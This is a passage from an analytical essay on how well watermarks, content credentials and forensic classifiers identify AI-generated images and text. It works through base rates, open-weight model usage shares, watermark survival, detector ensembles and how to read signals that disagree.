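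chance that an unmarked item is AI-made = π(1 − c) / (π(1 − c) + 1 − π)

Before looking for a mark, the verifier should put the chance that the content is AI-generated at 30%. Finding no mark lowers that chance to 21.5% for ordinary content, which is somewhat useful, but only to 28% for content from deceivers. A fact-checker looking at a suspicious political picture is much closer to the second case.

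### Adding a forensic detector

A forensic detector doesn't need a mark, so the verifier can run it on the 892 items that have none. If the detector catches 80% of AI content and wrongly flags 1% of human content, it flags about 154 of the 192 AI items and 7 of the 700 human ones. The share of all AI content caught rises from 36% to about 87%, and a flag on an unmarked item is right about 96% of the time.

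This assumes that the detector works as well on unmarked AI content as on AI content in general. It may not, for three reasons.

The detector's maker may have tested it mostly on output from the big commercial services, which mark their content. It might then catch 95% of content from operators that mark and 20% of everything else. If 80% of AI content comes from operators that mark, the detector's average is still 80%, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the difference. Total coverage would fall only slightly, to 82%, but coverage among deceivers would fall from 82% to 35%.

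Some changes that destroy marks, such as heavily compressing a picture or rewriting a text, can also damage the forensic traces a detector relies on. The items that lose their marks this way are then the hardest for the detector to catch.

Deceivers can also attack the detector directly. Young and colleagues cite research in which attacks pushed some detectors' catch rates below 70%, and in a few cases below 30%. But in Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on attacked images cut the success rate of one type of attack from 41% to 2%, though a new attack would require retraining.

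The table replaces the hypothetical detector with two results from *WildAIGC-Bench*, the test that used pictures as people had encountered them. Everything else stays the same.

| Detector | Total coverage | Flags on unmarked items that are right | Total coverage among deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 87% | 96% | 82% |
| Best AI model tested: 60% and 1.6% | 74% | 91% | 64% |
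| Average visual detector: 27.6% and 11.6% | 54% | 39% | 34% |

The average visual detector is wrong about most of the unmarked items it flags. A verifier who used one would catch more fakes than by checking marks alone, but would also accuse many honest photographers.

### How much AI use runs on open-weight models?

The best public figures on m come from gateways such as OpenRouter, which count the tokens they handle. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that closed models from outside China averaged about 70% of OpenRouter's tokens over the period it covered. Open models had 48.4% of tokens in the week of April 13, 2026, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 64% of OpenRouter's tokens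 in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Use of those models still grew nearly fortyfold, but total traffic grew even faster.

The open-weight share of tokens is also rising on a second gateway. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts it at 11% in April and 29% in June, and Vercel later reported 36% for July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports a record 62% on August 22 but warns against treating one gateway as the whole market.

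These numbers are a poor substitute for m. Many of the tokens that gateways count are code or intermediate steps that nobody publishes. Open models accounted for under half of OpenRouter's tokens in that April week but only 15.3% of the spending, so people may be using them mostly for cheap bulk work. Gateway counts also leave out consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and models that people run at home.

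Text from open-weight models can be marked. Most open-weight models on a gateway run on a hosting company's servers, and that company could add a watermark. But closed models can produce unmarked text, since OpenAI's API customers have to turn the mark on. So m for text could be well above or below the closed models' share.

The result is very different for images. In June, OpenAI's models made 53% of the images on Vercel's gateway and Google's made 39%. Both companies mark their images, so m is at least 0.92 for this group of paying developers. That figure leaves out anyone who runs an image generator on their own graphics card, as a careful hoaxer would.

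A hoaxer who uses an open-weight model gives up little quality. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its research on the subject, also lists gaps of about seven months in visual reasoning and six to seven months in hacking. None of these tests measures how realistic a faked photograph looks. But someone writing scam emails hardly needs the newest model, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

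### How many marks survive, and how many can a detector read?

Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, measures s and d together, using 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people posted on X in the model's first week. OpenAI's page detected its watermark in 36 of them, all posted on or after April 25, which suggests that OpenAI switched the mark on around then. Of the 55 images posted from that day on, 36 (65%) had a readable mark. The true rate for marked images may be higher, because some of the 55 may have been made before the switch or by another model.

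Multiplying the 65% by Vercel's 92% gives a coverage of about 0.60 for images, well above the invented figure of 0.36. If 30% of images are AI-made, an unmarked image would then have about a 15% chance of being AI-made. This estimate is rough because it combines data on one gateway's customers with data on one platform's users, and it doesn't apply to people who choose a model to avoid marks.

The schemes do much worse on text. Even if every closed model on OpenRouter had marked its text, m would have been about 0.52 in that April week. In tests of SynthID-Text on small models, detectors caught 39% of unedited 200-token passages. The product is 0.20, which doesn't account for the editing people often do before they publish.

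Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, compared the media directly. They made five outputs each of text, audio, images and video, and altered each in two ways. They had a model paraphrase or summarise the text, and altered the other media by adding noise and by either compressing the file or changing its speed. Detectors found the watermark in 19 of 20 altered images and videos but in only 1 of 20 altered texts and audio clips. The sample is tiny, and a summary is hardly the same text, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

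A viewer who relies on a platform's labels instead of checking files also depends on the platform to show what it finds. Earlier audits reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that at best about half of AI posts have carried labels, most of them added by creators.

### Which models do people use for abuse?

Known cases give a biased answer. OpenAI's mark exposed the McConnell picture, and Google's helped expose the picture of Merz with Epstein. Even if half of all political fakes came from downloaded models, every fake traced by a watermark would come from a company that adds watermarks. A list of solved cases therefore makes those companies' services look like the main source of abuse, whether or not they are.

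*Beyond Watermarks*, by Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta (Council on Foreign Relations, 2024), reports little evidence that watermarks work well on partial edits such as those made by "nudify" apps, which use AI to fill in part of a real photograph. The fake-nude apps that California's legislative analysts described were built on open-source models. Neither source counts how often each model is used to make sexual deepfakes, and the evidence on fraud lacks such counts too.

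Coverage may not matter much for sexual deepfakes, because a fake nude humiliates its subject even if everyone who sees it knows that AI made it. Young and colleagues considered 14 kinds of harm, including blackmail, phishing and sexual images, and expected marks and fingerprints to do little about some of them. Coverage matters more for fraud, because a fake invoice or a cloned voice works only while the victim believes it.

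### Tests of combined methods

Ali also tested whether several detectors together work better than one. The study ran each of the 200 GPT-Image-2 images and 200 Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014 through OpenAI's watermark check, three free classifiers that predated GPT-Image-2, and a commercial classifier from the company Hive.

| Rule for calling an image AI-made | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
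|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | 18% | 0% |
| Hive flags it | 84% | 0% |
| Any one of the five | 98% | 28% |
| At least two | 91.5% | 2% |
| At least three | 69% | 0% |

Requiring two detectors to agree removed most false alarms and lost few AI images. This works because different classifiers mostly make different mistakes. On a larger set of 2,000 photographs, two of the free classifiers wrongly flagged 336 and 110. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have flagged about 18 of the same photographs. At least two classifiers agreed on 33, which is more overlap than chance would produce but far less than if they had made the same mistakes.

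The watermark caught nothing that the classifiers had missed. It helped only as a second opinion, raising the number of images caught by the two-detector rule from 178 to 183. Losing the watermark, as happens with a downloaded model, would therefore have made little difference in this test. But the test included a strong commercial classifier that could apparently already recognize GPT-Image-2 images, since it identified that model as the most likely source of 70% of the images it caught. Images from a private variant of an open model would be harder to recognize. One of the free classifiers caught only 7.5% of 2,000 GPT-Image-2 images at its standard threshold.

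The results don't show that two detectors are better than one good one. Hive alone flagged none of the 200 photographs, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 1.8%, so the sample is too small to distinguish Hive's rate from that of the two-detector rule. Ali notes that a stricter threshold on a single classifier might do as well and leaves the comparison to later work. The photographs are more than a decade old, and modern phones process pictures much more heavily. The weak combination in *Fusion Under Component Failure* shows that adding detectors can make results worse.

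### When the signals disagree

Young and colleagues propose that a checking tool first look for a manifest in the file and stop if the signature is valid and the hash matches. Otherwise, the tool would look for a watermark that leads to a stored manifest, and then for a matching fingerprint. They keep AI classifiers outside this sequence, as a last resort for content that carries no record and as the main defence against malicious use of open-source models.

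This order suggests how to read the commonest conflicts.

| Signals | Reading |
|---|---|
| Valid AI credential, no watermark | Believe the credential if a company signed it on its own servers. The watermark may have faded or never existed. |
| Watermark, no credential | A normal result of uploading or taking a screenshot. An AI tool was involved, perhaps only for a small edit. |
| Watermark, but the credential's hash doesn't match | Somebody changed the file after signing. Compare it with the thumbnail, because a small change can alter the meaning. |
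| Valid camera credential and an AI watermark | Suspect a photograph of a screen or a faulty camera. Adding a watermark after the camera signed would have broken the hash. |
| No mark, but a classifier flags it | Look for a second classifier and an older copy. The flag's value depends on the base rate. |

When a watermark detector and a classifier disagree, the watermark detector is usually the one to trust. Ali mentions that Google tested a version of SynthID set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. At that rate and the invented coverage of 0.36, a mark is 360 times as likely to turn up on an AI item as on a human one. A classifier that catches 80% of AI items is only about five times as likely to leave a human item unflagged as an AI one. If 30% of items are AI-made, a marked item that the classifier doesn't flag is still AI-made about 97% of the time, assuming the two tools make unrelated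 errors and nobody has forged the mark.

Forgery complicates that calculation. Someone can discredit a real photograph by passing it through a generator, and this also works against classifiers, because they correctly flag the near-copy. Adding detectors won't solve this, because they will all flag the copy, so the verifier has to find the original.

### Is it worth marking the honest majority?

Klyman and DiResta think watermarks are worth pursuing because they add friction for ordinary users and probably reduce the volume of manipulative content. Susser and colleagues agree with critics that watermarks are poor evidence about a single item, but would use them to measure how much AI content is entering, for example, a music service or a collection of scientific papers. They compare this to testing wastewater to track a disease through a town.

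Using the coverage formula, a music service that finds marks in 10.8% of uploads and knows that coverage is 0.36 can estimate that AI made 30% of them. But coverage is hard to know. If musicians move to unmarked models and m falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the service finds marks in only 8.1% of uploads. If it still assumes coverage is 0.36, it will conclude that AI music has dropped to 22.5%, although the true share is still 30%. Susser and colleagues point out that watermark detection needs less outside calibration than wastewater testing, because the provider controls both the mark and the detector. That is true of the detector's errors, but the provider still can't tell how much AI content never had a mark. Without an independent check, the marked share is only a minimum for the total AI share.

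One objection to marking AI content is that it makes unmarked fakes more credible. Klyman and DiResta expect propagandists to exploit this by building models that don't mark their output, and by putting false marks on real pictures. Experiments give the objection some support. In some of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, labels made unlabelled fakes more believable and reduced belief in true claims that came with AI content. Others found that labels help people recognise AI content and resist misinformation.

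In the invented example, the chance that an item is AI-made falls from 30% to 21.5% if it is unmarked, so some extra trust in unmarked content is justified. The problem is that people extend this trust to unmarked content from deceivers, where the chance is 28%. Better marking makes this worse. If coverage of ordinary AI content reached 95%, only about 2% of unmarked items would be AI-made and people would reasonably learn to trust them, but the figure for deceivers would still be 28%. Young and colleagues describe the same paradox for classifiers, which people trust more as they improve, so each miss does more damage.

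I would not give up marking for that reason, because most AI content isn't meant to deceive, and a mark settles its origin with little effort. But the benefit comes almost entirely from marks that detectors find. Platforms and checking tools should report those marks, but they should not show a green tick or the word "authentic" when they find none. They should reserve those labels for files with a valid record from a camera or publisher that the reader trusts.
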